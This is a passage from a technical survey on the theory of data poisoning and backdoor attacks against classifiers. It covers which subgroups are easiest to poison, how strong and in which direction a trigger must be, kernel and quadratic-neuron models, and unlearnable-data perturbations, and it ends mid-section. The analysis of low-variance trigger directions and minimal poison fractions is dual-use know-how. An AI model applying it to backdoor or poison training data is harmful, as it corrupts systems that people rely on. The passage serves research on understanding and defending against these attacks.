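Within the groups, the ratios predict damage less reliably. Adult has the highest value of both ratios, yet it suffers slightly more damage than the two easiest digit pairs. For logistic regression, Adult has a lower Sep/SD than dogs and fish (4.62 against 5.03) but a much smaller rise in error (2.5 points against 6.8). The figures for Adult also depend on Suya and colleagues' choice to compute the ratios only on test samples that the clean model classified correctly. On the full test set, the ratios track the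 final error after poisoning, and most of Adult's final error was present before poisoning.

On Enron, Suya and colleagues used a defence that removed training samples too far from their class centre or too far out along the line between the centres. This restricted where poison could lie, raising Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 while Sep/SD stayed near 1.18. The attack still raised the error by 25.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for the digits 4 and 9, which have a similar Sep/Size of 0.14. The restriction therefore helped much less than Sep/Size alone would suggest, perhaps because the Enron classes still overlapped as much as before.

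Better features can improve both ratios at once. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from LeNet, a small network, and from ResNet-18, a deeper one, at five stages of its training. Deeper and longer-trained networks gave higher ratios and smaller rises in error, with a correlation of −0.98 between the rise in error and each ratio. Because this figure comes from only six sets of features, in which both ratios rose together, the effects of the two ratios cannot be separated using these results. Suya and colleagues describe their findings only as correlations, and the ratios do not give the size of the rise in error.

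### Why some groups are easier to poison than others

An adversary may want errors on only one group of inputs. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets with different amounts of class separation and label noise. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the samples labelled −1 in each cluster. They defined an attack's difficulty as the number of poisoned samples needed to make a linear support vector machine misclassify half the group, divided by the number of clean samples.

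When the classes overlapped heavily, nearly every group was easy to attack. In one such dataset, even the hardest group required only 3.5% poisoning. Groups in datasets with well-separated classes were harder to attack on average, but their difficulty varied much more. In one of these datasets, the poisoning required ranged from about 5% to nearly 36%.

Rose and colleagues tested four predictors of how hard a group is to attack. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on it had little correlation with difficulty. The best predictor was the loss difference, which is how much the loss on the whole clean training set rises when a model must misclassify at least half the group. Two groups can be about the same size and the same distance from the boundary, yet one can need twice as much poison as the other. If a group lies at the edge of the data, the boundary can move past it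 without misclassifying other samples. A straight boundary has to misclassify many other clean samples too if they surround the group. As with a single input, the attack is easiest when the model's prediction depends on directions in which the clean loss is nearly flat.

The loss difference also predicted difficulty on Adult, where Rose and colleagues attacked 2,736 groups defined by attributes such as occupation, sex and education. The groups' descriptions predicted difficulty less well. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, an attacker could more easily make the model misclassify a group as high earners if more people of the same description were high earners. But difficulty still varied widely among groups with similar shares of high earners. For women in clerical jobs, it was 0.07 if their relationship status was "not in family" and 0.02 if it was "unmarried".

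The correlation may partly reflect how the attack works. The attack adds poisoned samples to push training towards a target model that misclassifies the group, and Rose and colleagues used the same set of target models to calculate the loss difference. For one group, the attack needed 87 poisoned samples with a good target model and 647 with a poor one. A better attack might need fewer still, so the measured numbers are only upper limits on what an adversary needs. The study also covers only linear support vector machines on fairly simple data.

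*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of robustness for a single input that does not depend on any attack. The adversary can change only training labels, and the measure is the smallest number of changes after which some linear classifier fits all the resulting training labels and gives that input the adversary's chosen label. This equals the smallest number of original training labels that a linear classifier must get wrong to give the input that label. The measure is therefore close to the loss difference, but it counts errors instead of using the hinge loss.

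Deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so probably no efficient method works for every dataset. Gupta and colleagues prove this by translating the vertex cover problem, the problem of finding a small set of points in a network that touches every link. They turn each point and each link into a training sample and choose the target so that a link's sample can keep its label only if the label of one of the link's endpoints changes.

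They compute lower and upper bounds instead. For the lower bound, they split the training set into parts, solve each part exactly and add the results. A single classifier has to serve all the parts, so it needs at least this many changes. In tests on 15 datasets, the average number of changes needed could be as low as 3% of the labels. For one image of a handwritten 0, changing two labels out of thousands was enough to allow a classifier that labels it a 4. The measure guarantees only that such a classifier exists, and training with an ordinary loss may produce a different one.

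### How far a trigger must move the data

In a backdoor attack, the adversary can move poisoned samples to a region where clean samples are rare, so that the clean data does much less to counteract them. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) calculates how far the samples have to move. In its model, the adversary picks each training sample with probability ε, adds αv to the input and gives it the target label. The results cover any learner flexible enough to fit the mixture of clean and poisoned data as well as it would fit clean data alone.

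Let R_clean be the model's expected loss on clean inputs, R_trigger its loss on triggered inputs and R_mix its loss on the poisoned mixture, each measured against the best possible prediction for that kind of data. Let T(r) be the probability that a clean input lies at least r from its class mean, measured along v, for whichever class makes it larger. For losses such as absolute error, and a constant K, they prove

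R_clean ≤ [R_mix + K·T(α/4)] / (1 − ε)

R_trigger ≤ [R_mix + K·T(α/4)] / ε.

The bounds hold when α is at least four times the distance between the class means along v. The term R_mix usually goes to zero as the training set grows. The other term measures how much clean and triggered inputs overlap. Where they overlap, the same input appears with conflicting labels, which no amount of data can resolve. Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds showing that substantial overlap does harm.

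At ε = 5%, the bound for triggered inputs is 19 times the bound for clean ones, because poisoned samples are so rare that a model can do badly on them and still perform well on the mixture. Raising ε strengthens the guarantee that the backdoor works but weakens the guarantee of clean accuracy.

For normally distributed classes with covariance Σ, the overlap shrinks fastest when v is the direction in which the data vary least. T(α/4) then falls roughly as exp(−α²/(32s²)), where s is the standard deviation along v. Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if the losses on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's loss would. If that loss falls as a power of N, the squared trigger strength α² must grow in proportion to ln N, so going from a thousand training samples to a million multiplies the required α by only about 1.4. If the clean data do not vary at all along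 v, any α above zero is enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) concerns attacks that need just one poisoned sample.

Their experiments agree with the theory about trigger strength. They added a small square patch to 5% of the training images and raised its pixel value from 1 to 30 on a scale of 255. On CIFAR-10, the share of triggered images classified as the adversary intended rose from 51% to 99%, and clean accuracy from 82% to 93%.

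The evidence about direction is weaker. In a simulation with two-dimensional data, the attack worked best when the trigger was at right angles to the line between the class means. That was also the direction of least variance, so either property could explain the result. Wang and colleagues also found that three stealthier attacks changed images most, relative to normal variation, in dimensions that vary little. But dividing by normal variation makes changes in those dimensions look larger, which may account for part of the pattern.

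### Why a stronger trigger can fail

Wang and colleagues strengthened the trigger in training and at test time together, which an adversary may not be able to do. For example, an adversary can edit training images freely, but the size of a sticker on a stop sign limits the trigger that a camera will see at test time. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) therefore keep the test trigger fixed in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* and vary only α, the trigger's strength in training.

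The clean data form a Gaussian mixture. Half the inputs have label +1 and mean μ, the other half have label −1 and mean −μ, and both classes have covariance Σ. The adversary takes samples labeled −1 that make up a fraction ε of the training set, adds αv to each and changes its label to +1. The model is linear with weights θ, and training adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss.

The number of input dimensions p and the number of samples N grow together, with p/N approaching a constant κ. Some sampling noise therefore remains however large the dataset becomes, whereas classical statistics usually assumes that N is far larger than p, so that the noise disappears.

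The clean alignment μᵀθ measures how strongly the trained model responds to the real difference between the classes, and the trigger alignment vᵀθ measures how strongly it responds to the trigger. Triggered inputs from class −1 have an average score of α_test × vᵀθ − μᵀθ, where α_test is the strength of the trigger at test time. The model gives the adversary's answer when an input's score is positive.

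Flynn and colleagues also assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For squared loss, this gives

trigger alignment = Aα / (B + Cα²),

where

- A = ετg_v(1 + 2τ(1 − ε)g_μ)
- B = 1 + τg_μ
- C = ετg_v(1 + τ(1 − ε)g_μ).

The quantities g_μ = μᵀRμ and g_v = vᵀRv use the resolvent matrix R = (λI + τΣ)⁻¹. The number τ, which lies between 0 and 1, corrects for the limited amount of data and does not depend on the trigger.

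For small α, the alignment grows in proportion to α. For large α, it falls as 1/α. In between, it peaks at α = √(B/C). With ε = 0.05 and both τg_μ and τg_v equal to 1, A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975, so the peak is near α = 4.5:

| α in training | Trigger alignment | Clean alignment | Average score with a test trigger of 5 | Average score with a test trigger equal to α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.069 | 0.452 | −0.11 | −0.38 |
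| 4.5 | 0.164 | 0.469 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.485 | −0.13 | 0.93 |

The alignment is almost the same at α = 1 and α = 20, but for different reasons. At α = 1, the poisoned samples still look like ordinary members of class −1, so the model does not fit most of their labels. At α = 20, they are easy to distinguish, and a small weight on the trigger is enough to fit them. The squared loss pushes their score towards 1. Without the trigger they would score about −0.49, so the trigger has to add about 1.49, which takes a weight of about 1.49/α. Such a small weight has little effect when the test trigger is weaker than the training one.

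The last two columns show why these results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. If the adversary can use the training trigger at test time, strengthening it keeps improving the attack. If the test trigger is fixed, the average score in this example is positive only when the training trigger has intermediate strength.

Flynn and colleagues prove that such a peak exists for a broad class of convex losses, not just squared loss. For logistic loss, the alignment falls at least as fast as (log α)/α when the trigger is very strong, because samples the model already classifies confidently contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

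More poison does not always help either. In the example above, increasing ε from 5% to 20% raises the trigger alignment from 0.069 to 0.220 when α = 1. When α = 20, the alignment stays at 0.071 because the model already has about as much weight as it needs to fit the poison. For even stronger triggers, adding poison reduces the alignment. An earlier, simpler model in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* predicts that the success rate rises in proportion to ε when ε is small and then levels off. That model gives every input direction the same variance, so it cannot distinguish strong trigger directions from weak ones.

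### Why clean accuracy rises with the trigger

In the example, clean alignment also increases with α, from 0.450 when there is no trigger towards a limit of 0.487, compared with 0.500 without any poison. When α is zero, the poisoned samples are mislabelled samples with no trigger, and the model can fit them only by weakening its response to the real difference between the classes. A strong trigger lets the model fit them with a separate weight along v, so the poison interferes less with the rest of the model.

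Higher clean alignment does not automatically mean higher accuracy. Multiplying all the weights of a linear classifier by the same positive number raises the alignment without changing any answer. With unlimited data, Flynn and colleagues find that accuracy depends hardly at all on the alignment once the trigger is strong. With limited data, the weights also contain random errors, which add a noise term ζ to the variance of the score. Ignoring the small contribution of the trigger,

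clean accuracy ≈ Φ( h / √(s²h²/‖μ‖² + ζ) ),

where h is the clean alignment, s² is the variance of the data along μ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ζ is zero, h cancels out. If ζ is positive, a larger h makes the real signal stand out more from the noise. For two classes of CIFAR-10 images, with p/N about 0.32, Flynn and colleagues calculate that this noise makes up 19.7% of the variance of the score, and the trigger less than half a percent.

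As α rises towards its peak value, the attack becomes more effective and accuracy on clean inputs improves. Clean accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to detect a backdoor.

### Why low-variance directions are weak points

The formula depends on the trigger's direction only through g_v, and the alignment increases with g_v at every trigger strength. If v is an eigenvector of Σ (a direction in which the data vary independently of the others) with variance s_v², then g_v = 1/(λ + τs_v²). For a trigger of a given size, the alignment is therefore greatest when the trigger points in the direction with the smallest variance.

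Clean data barely constrain the model's weight in a direction v along which all clean inputs have nearly the same value, because changing that weight hardly changes any clean prediction. Only the penalty λ limits the weight, so a few poisoned samples can largely determine it. In a direction where clean inputs vary a lot, the same weight would add large errors to their scores, so training would keep it small.

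The peak height grows with the square root of g_v, and the trigger strength at the peak falls by the same factor. If τg_v rises from 1 to 50 in the example, the highest alignment rises from 0.16 to 1.16 and the best training strength falls from 4.5 to 0.64. A trigger in a low-variance direction can therefore be both fainter and more effective. This effect comes from the factor H⁻¹, which also made slight changes to training images so powerful in Koh and Liang's experiments.

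Variance can help or hinder the adversary, depending on its direction. Wide spread along the classifier's weight vector helps indiscriminate poisoning because it leaves many samples near the boundary, where a small shift misclassifies them. Narrow spread along the trigger helps a backdoor attack because it makes the trigger easier to learn, and a dataset can easily have both weaknesses.

### Checks on images

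Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10 images of planes and cars, using about 9,600 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. They poisoned 5% of the training set with a 2×2-pixel patch in one corner and varied its strength, α, from 0 to 1.5, while keeping the test trigger's strength at 0.5. They trained logistic regression on these images and on artificial Gaussian data with the same class means and covariance. On both datasets, clean accuracy rose with α and attack success peaked at an intermediate α, close to the theory's predictions. The agreement suggests that, for a linear classifier on these two classes, the means and covariance account for most of a patch trigger's effect.

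ResNet-18, trained on the same images, showed the same two patterns. The test of direction used 20 eigenvectors of the covariance as triggers, from the lowest variance to the highest, all with a strength of 0.5. Attacks worked best along the low-variance directions. These results are averages over 25 training runs, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they support the theory only qualitatively because the theory assumes fixed features, whereas ResNet-18 learns its own during training. Researchers can analyse feature learning exactly in some much simpler networks, such as those with quadratic neurons.

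### What the Gaussian model leaves out

A Gaussian model describes each class only by its mean and covariance, so it gives the same prediction for two datasets that agree on both, even if one consists of smooth clouds and the other of tight clusters. This matters most for features that are usually absent. A word that appears in one email out of a thousand has very low variance, but it may determine the classification when it does appear. Covariance does not distinguish such a word from a feature that always stays close to its average. The model also places no limits on the inputs, whereas real pixel values are bounded, and it covers only triggers of the form αv.

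The other main assumption is that the trigger is unrelated to the class difference. This is stricter than requiring v and μ to be perpendicular, because vᵀΣᵏμ must approach zero for every k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which rules out indirect links through correlated features. Flynn and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for a small patch, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

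The assumption that vᵀθ is zero before poisoning is less reasonable when the trigger resembles the target class, because a clean model already responds to features that real members of the class often have. Flynn and colleagues give exact formulas for this case under squared loss. The alignment still has a single peak at a finite strength, but it now depends on the trigger's overlap with the class difference as well as on g_v, and the lowest-variance direction need not be the strongest.

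## What changes when a network learns its own features

During training, a linear classifier can only change how much weight it gives to the features it receives, while a neural network can also change the features themselves. Poisoned samples can therefore lead the network to learn a new feature that responds to the trigger, as well as shift the weights on existing features.

Theorists compare two extremes. In lazy training, the network's parameters move so little that a first-order expansion around their starting values θ_start describes the whole of training:

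f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_start) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ_start), where φ(x) = ∇f(x; θ_start).

When the parameters stay close to their initial values during training, the network is effectively linear in them, and φ(x), the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, acts as a fixed list of features for each input x. The neural tangent kernel, K(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), measures how similar two inputs are. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, this kernel stays constant, and training with squared loss amounts to linear regression on φ. In feature learning, the parameters move far enough to change φ, so the kernel comes to depend on the training data, including any poisoned samples.

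### Poisoning a fixed kernel

An early theory of backdoors in neural networks used the lazy approximation. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, asked what a single poisoned sample does to a kernel model that fits every training sample exactly. Write φ⊥(x) for the part of φ(x) that no combination of the clean training samples' features can reproduce. Adding a poisoned sample x_p with label y_p changes the prediction on another input x_a by

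[φ⊥(x_p)ᵀφ⊥(x_a) / ‖φ⊥(x_p)‖²] × (y_p − f(x_p)).

The last factor is the clean model's error on the poisoned sample. The fraction measures how much of the correction for this error carries over to x_a. Only φ⊥ appears because the clean data already determine the prediction in every other direction. For a clean training sample φ⊥ is zero, so the poison does not change its prediction.

Suppose x_p is a clean training image with a trigger of strength α added, and x_a is another with a trigger of strength α_test. For weak triggers, φ⊥(x_p) is proportional to α and φ⊥(x_a) to α_test, so the fraction is proportional to α_test/α. Halving the trigger's strength in training therefore doubles its effect at test time, because the model has to fit the poisoned label exactly and needs a larger weight to do so when the trigger is fainter. Flynn and colleagues found the same 1/α decline, but only for strong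 triggers, because their model can leave faint poison unfitted.

Hayase and Oh used the kernel to design poisoned images for a network that distinguishes trucks from deer. Ten of these images in a training set of about 8,000 gave an attack success rate of 72.1%, compared with 21.3% for ten images that carried the full trigger. The designed images contained fainter versions of the trigger used at test time, and the trigger in each image was fainter when fewer images were used, which is consistent with the formula.

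The success rate depended heavily on which kernel was used to design the images. The 72.1% came from the kernel of a network already trained on clean data, so this version of the lazy theory relied on features the network had learned. Images designed with the kernel of an untrained network succeeded only 11.3% of the time, and those designed with the kernel of an infinitely wide network 23.1%. Both sets worked well on the kernels they were designed for, so they failed because those kernels were poor models of the real network.

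Even the trained kernel predicted the real network's behaviour poorly when there was very little poison. With one poisoned image, it predicted an attack success rate of 85.2%, but the rate on the real network was 11.0%. With 30 images, the figures were 96.4% and 90.7%. The images were optimised against the kernel, so these gaps do not show that lazy models are more vulnerable than real networks.

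Models with fixed features also differ in vulnerability, because a few poisoned samples can control predictions across a whole dataset only if their influence extends that far. Hayase and Oh compared the neural tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, under which similarity falls with distance. Both had a clean accuracy of 93%. One poisoned image was enough to backdoor the tangent kernel on the training images, while ten achieved a success rate of only 11% with the Laplace kernel. In a three-dimensional toy dataset, clean points stretched from −100 to 100 along one axis, with a single poisoned point at the centre. The trigger could reverse every test prediction under the tangent kernel but reversed only one under the Laplace kernel, where the poison had a negligible effect more than 10 units away.

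### A neuron that can detect the trigger

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solve a model that is just large enough to compare the two extremes. It is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = wᵀx + (β/2)(uᵀx)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares the input's component along a feature direction u, and the curvature β determines how strongly the neuron responds to it. Setting β to zero gives the linear model, which represents lazy training. In the feature-learning case, u is fixed along the trigger direction, adjusted for the covariance of the data (u proportional to Σ⁻¹v), and training fits w, β and c.

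The clean data are again two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ. The adversary takes samples from class +1, adds αv and changes their label to −1, so an attack succeeds when a triggered input gets a negative score. Training minimises the expected squared loss, as if there were unlimited data. Two numbers describe the geometry:

- S = √(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) measures the separation of the classes relative to the noise. The clean model's accuracy is Φ(S), or 93.3% when S is 1.5.
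- T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) measures a trigger of strength 1 in the same units, so a trigger of strength α moves an input by αT standard deviations.

The results below also assume that the trigger is unrelated to the class difference, meaning μᵀΣ⁻¹v = 0.

Without poison, the best β is zero. The two classes have the same covariance, so squaring a component of the input does not help to separate them. Poison changes this because the relabelled samples lie far out along v. For small ε, training produces

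β ≈ −ε(αT)² (1 + 2S²)/(1 + S²).

The neuron has become a trigger detector because it now gives a more negative score to any input with a large positive or negative component along the trigger.

Poison lowers a triggered input's score by an amount proportional to εα² in the linear model and εα⁴ in the quadratic neuron. In the linear model, poison creates a weight proportional to εα along the trigger direction, and a triggered input lies a distance proportional to α along that direction. In the quadratic neuron, the curvature is proportional to εα², and the neuron multiplies it by the square of the distance.

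With S = 1.5, T = 1, ε = 0.5% and α = 5, the exact solution gives triggered inputs an average score of 0.49 in the linear model and −0.28 in the quadratic neuron. The attack succeeds on 14% of inputs in the linear model and 68% in the quadratic neuron.

If u stays fixed at a random direction instead, the detector nearly disappears, because the curvature is proportional to the overlap uᵀv, which is typically only T/√d for a random direction in d dimensions. A lazy quadratic neuron with thousands of inputs therefore behaves almost like a linear classifier, even though it has the same form as a neuron that learns u.

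### How strong the trigger must be

Seddik and Seddik then let ε shrink while the trigger grows just fast enough to keep the attack working. In this limit the success rate is

without feature learning: Φ( −S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × εα²T²/(1 + εα²T²) )

with feature learning: Φ( −S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] × εα⁴T⁴/(2 + εα⁴T⁴) ).

For a target success rate a, let r = S(S + Φ⁻¹(a))/(1 + 2S²) and k = r/(1 − r). Solving for α gives the trigger strength that the adversary needs:

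without feature learning: α = (1/T)(k/ε)^(1/2)

with feature learning: α = (1/T)(2k/ε)^(1/4).

With S = 1.5, T = 1 and a target of 90%, k is about 3.14. Seddik and Seddik measure poison as a share of the class it comes from, so 1% in their formulas is ε = 0.5% of the whole training set.

| Poison fraction ε | α needed without feature learning | α needed with feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25.1 | 5.95 |
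| 0.05% | 79.3 | 10.6 |
| 0.005% | 251 | 18.8 |

If the poison becomes a hundred times rarer, the trigger must be ten times stronger in the linear model but only about three times stronger in the quadratic neuron. A defender who relied on the linear model would therefore expect a much more visible trigger than the adversary needs, and the error would grow as the poison became rarer. The required strength still rises in both models, which matters for whether this theory can explain attacks that need only a constant number of poisoned samples.

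At ordinary poison fractions, the limiting formula somewhat underestimates the trigger strength an adversary needs. At ε = 0.5% and α = 5.95, the exact solution for the quadratic neuron gives about 80% success, and reaching 90% requires α of about 7.7. The detector amplifies random variation along the trigger as well as the trigger itself, but this matters less as α grows. The required strength for the linear model, 25.1, hardly changes, so at this fraction feature learning reduces the required strength by a factor of about 3.3, not 4.2.

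Feature learning does not raise the highest success rate the adversary can reach. In both models, this rate approaches Φ((1 + S²)/S) for small ε, which is 98.5% when S is 1.5. The rate stays below 100% because the clean samples make the models keep some weight on the real class difference, and some triggered inputs have features so typical of class +1 that they outweigh the trigger.

Overall clean accuracy changes only at order ε² in both models, because the order-ε changes within the two classes cancel. In the example with ε = 0.5%, accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points in the class the adversary took samples from and rises by the same amount in the other. These changes would be hard to notice without a very large test set.

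### Two apparent conflicts with the linear theory

Seddik and Seddik describe triggers in high-variance directions as easy for the adversary to use, but their formula implies the reverse, because it divides the trigger's size by the noise in its direction. Suppose v is an eigenvector of Σ. Compared with a variance of 1, a variance of 4 gives T = √(1/4) = 0.5 and doubles the required α, while a variance of 0.25 gives T = 2 and halves it. This matches Flynn and colleagues' finding that triggers work best where clean inputs vary least.

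The other conflict is over strong triggers: the success rate keeps rising with α in the quadratic neuron, whereas Flynn and colleagues found that it peaks. Seddik and Seddik, like Wang and colleagues, strengthen the trigger in training and at test time together.

The trained weights in the quadratic neuron do peak. For small ε, the linear model's weight along the trigger is proportional to εαT/(1 + ε(αT)²), which is largest at αT = 1/√ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.5%. The detector's curvature is largest at αT = (2/ε)^(1/4), or about 4.5, and then falls as 1/α². If the test trigger is fixed, feature learning may make overshooting easier, because the detector peaks at a much lower training strength and then declines faster.

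### Evidence from four datasets

Seddik and Seddik tested their formulas on artificial Gaussian data and on pairs of classes from three image collections: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They searched for the trigger strength that gave 60% or 90% success at values of ε from 0.5% to 18%. When trigger strength was plotted against ε on logarithmic axes, the slopes were close to the predicted values of −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the quadratic neuron.

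For the image collections, the training samples came from Gaussians with the same means and covariance as the images. The slopes therefore confirm the algebra on realistic covariances, but they do not show that real images, which are not Gaussian, obey the same law. All the triggers pointed in the direction of highest variance, which according to the formula is the hardest direction for the adversary to use.

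These are the reported results at ε = 0.5%, with the quadratic neuron's figure before the linear model's:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | Success at α = 1 (%) | Success at α = 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 93 / 93 | 8 / 8 | 70 / 33 |
| MNIST | 97 / 85 | 97 / 15 | 100 / 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97 / 94 | 95 / 7 | 99 / 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71 / 66 | 53 / 33 | 99 / 42 |

As expected, on the artificial data the models have the same clean accuracy, and the quadratic neuron is at a disadvantage only when the trigger is strong enough for α⁴ to matter.

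The contrast on MNIST, 97% against 15% at α = 1, is much larger but harder to interpret. In theory, both models should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but one has 97% and the other 85%, so they differ in more than their response to poison. The gap in attack success is also larger than the formulas predict. The linear model's success rates roughly fit T = 2.4, and with that value the attack on the quadratic neuron should succeed on less than a quarter of triggered inputs at α = 1. Something other than the predicted detector probably contributed to the gap.

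In a separate experiment, Seddik and Seddik trained the same neural network with frozen features and with learned features. On all four datasets, the network with learned features needed a smaller trigger at every poison fraction they tried. This supports the direction of the effect outside the solvable model, but not necessarily the exponent of −1/4.

The theory also assumes a direction u that favours the adversary, but ordinary training might produce a different one. To check this, Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other parameters, at ε = 5%. The learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at αT = 4, and 64% at αT = 16. The success rate stayed within 3 percentage points of the best possible for any direction. Partial overlap is enough because the detector starts to dominate once the overlap exceeds roughly (2ε)^(1/4) of its maximum, which is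 about a third at ε = 0.5% and a tenth at ε = 0.005%.

### Complexity and regularisation

A network's susceptibility also depends on how freely it can fit unusual samples. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, measured this by introducing the poison gradually. For each weight t between 0 and 1, they trained a model to minimise

(loss on clean data) + t × (loss on poisoned data) + λ × (penalty on large parameters).

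The backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against t. If it falls steeply near t = 0, the model learns the backdoor even when the poison counts for very little. The slope at t = 0 is

−∇L_trigger(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_Q(θ),

where L_trigger is the loss on triggered test inputs, L_Q is the loss on the poisoned samples, and H now includes the curvature of the penalty. It equals the combined influence of all the poisoned samples on all the triggered test inputs, so the curve extends influence functions from a single estimate at t = 0 to the whole path from a clean model to a poisoned one.

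In a two-dimensional example, Cinà and colleagues trained the same support vector machine with strong and with weak regularisation. The strongly regularised model learned the backdoor only when t, the weight on poisoned samples, was near 1, so that they counted almost as much as clean ones. The weakly regularised model bent its decision boundary around the poisoned samples at a low t. Across their experiments, vulnerability depended on the model's complexity, the fraction of poisoned samples, and the trigger's size and visibility.

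They also found settings in which models classified clean inputs accurately but did not learn the backdoor. They attribute this to the backdoor requiring a much more complex decision function, which a sufficiently strong penalty prevents. The formula for the slope suggests why the same penalty can have little effect on clean accuracy. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the penalty changes the factor 1/h to about 1/(h + λ). With λ = 0.1, this reduces the response by 9% in a direction with curvature 1, but by 91% in a direction with curvature 0.01. Clean data mostly determine the model in directions of high curvature, and the best triggers lie in directions of low curvature.

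Complexity in this sense is separate from feature learning. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the linear models and support vector machines received features from a fixed pretrained network. These models were all lazy, and Cinà and colleagues varied their complexity only through the penalty and the kernel. They also fine-tuned two deep networks, using the number of training epochs and the size of the network as rough measures of complexity. Longer training gives a network more opportunity both to fit unusual samples and to change its features, so the two effects are difficult to separate in the fine-tuned networks.

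### Perturbations as shortcuts

Some indiscriminate attacks keep every label correct and slightly alter nearly every training image. Networks trained on these images fit them well but fail on clean ones. A popular explanation is that the perturbations act as shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but are missing at test time.

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this by keeping only the perturbations, each with the label of its image. Linear classifiers fitted the perturbations from leading attacks with 91.5% to 100% accuracy, compared with 49.9% for clean CIFAR-10 images. The attacks had different objectives, some minimising the training loss and others maximising it, but all produced patterns that are much easier to separate than the clean images.

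Yu and colleagues tested whether easy patterns were enough by generating perturbations at random, with a separate cluster for each class and without using any image or network. Training on images with these patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.69% to 13.54%. Perturbations from six published attacks had reduced it to between 6.25% and 56.65%. An attack evidently doesn't need to exploit anything specific to the images or the network.

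They conclude that linear separability is sufficient, but one of their experiments limits this claim. When they generated random patterns pixel by pixel instead of in patches, clean accuracy stayed high, even though a linear classifier could in principle separate the patterns just as well. Training used random crops and flips, which can destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions. A shortcut therefore has to remain easy to recognise after training has altered the image.

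The shortcut also has to cover nearly all the data. With random patterns on 80% of CIFAR-10, a network reached 86.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 86.5% it reached when trained only on the clean 20%. The network learned almost nothing from the altered images, but they did little damage. When the patterns covered one whole class, accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other classes stayed at 94.7%. This helps explain why indiscriminate attacks of this sort need to poison so much of the data. A backdoor needs far fewer samples because the network only has to use the trigger when it is present.

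### A counterexample to linear separability

A perturbation can be effective without being linearly separable. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* with autoregressive perturbations, in which each pixel depends on its neighbours through a fixed rule. A linear classifier fitted these patterns with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% on clean images in the same test. Yet networks trained on the perturbed images fell to chance accuracy.

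The result rules out linear separability as a necessary condition, but a broader shortcut account could still be correct. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it may easily detect a rule relating neighbouring pixels that a linear classifier cannot. How easy a feature is to learn would then depend on the architecture. It is difficult to measure this ease without training the network and seeing which feature it uses, which would make the explanation circular.

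Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also tested whether poisoned networks learn anything useful. They saved each network after every epoch, froze its features and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. A network with random features reached 35.97% accuracy this way. These are the best results for some of the poisoned networks:

| Perturbation in training | Accuracy with a new last layer (%) | Linear classifier's accuracy on the perturbations (%) |
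|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 69.99 | 100 |
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 66.79 | 100 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 | 39.58 |
| Error-minimising, one pattern per class | 34.09 | 100 |

For six of the eleven perturbed datasets, the poisoned features beat random ones by at least 10 percentage points. In those cases, much of the harm came from how the last layer used the features. But error-minimising patterns, which lower the training loss, could leave the features slightly worse than random. The linear classifier's accuracy doesn't distinguish these outcomes, because it was 100% for both the best and the worst features in the table.

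The shortcut account oversimplifies the order in which networks learn features. Yu and colleagues showed that their random patterns were easy to separate and that clean accuracy stayed low throughout training, but they did not directly measure which features the network learned first. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained networks on random noise and autoregressive patterns, clean accuracy rose early and then dropped to chance. Useful features formed in the first epochs, and later training damaged them. When the poisons were adversarial examples, the features improved throughout training even though clean accuracy was very low. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this improvement to perturbations that contain features networks really use for classification.

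The evidence of the cause is more direct for patterns that are the same across a whole class. Researchers fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed images and removed the directions it used from every image. Networks could then learn from the data again. Separable patterns can therefore cause the harm in attacks that use them, though other attacks work without them.

### When networks learn different triggers

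Backdoors raise the same question of timing. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, followed the representation of clean and triggered images through 120 epochs. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log[ p(x, z) / (p(x)p(z)) ].

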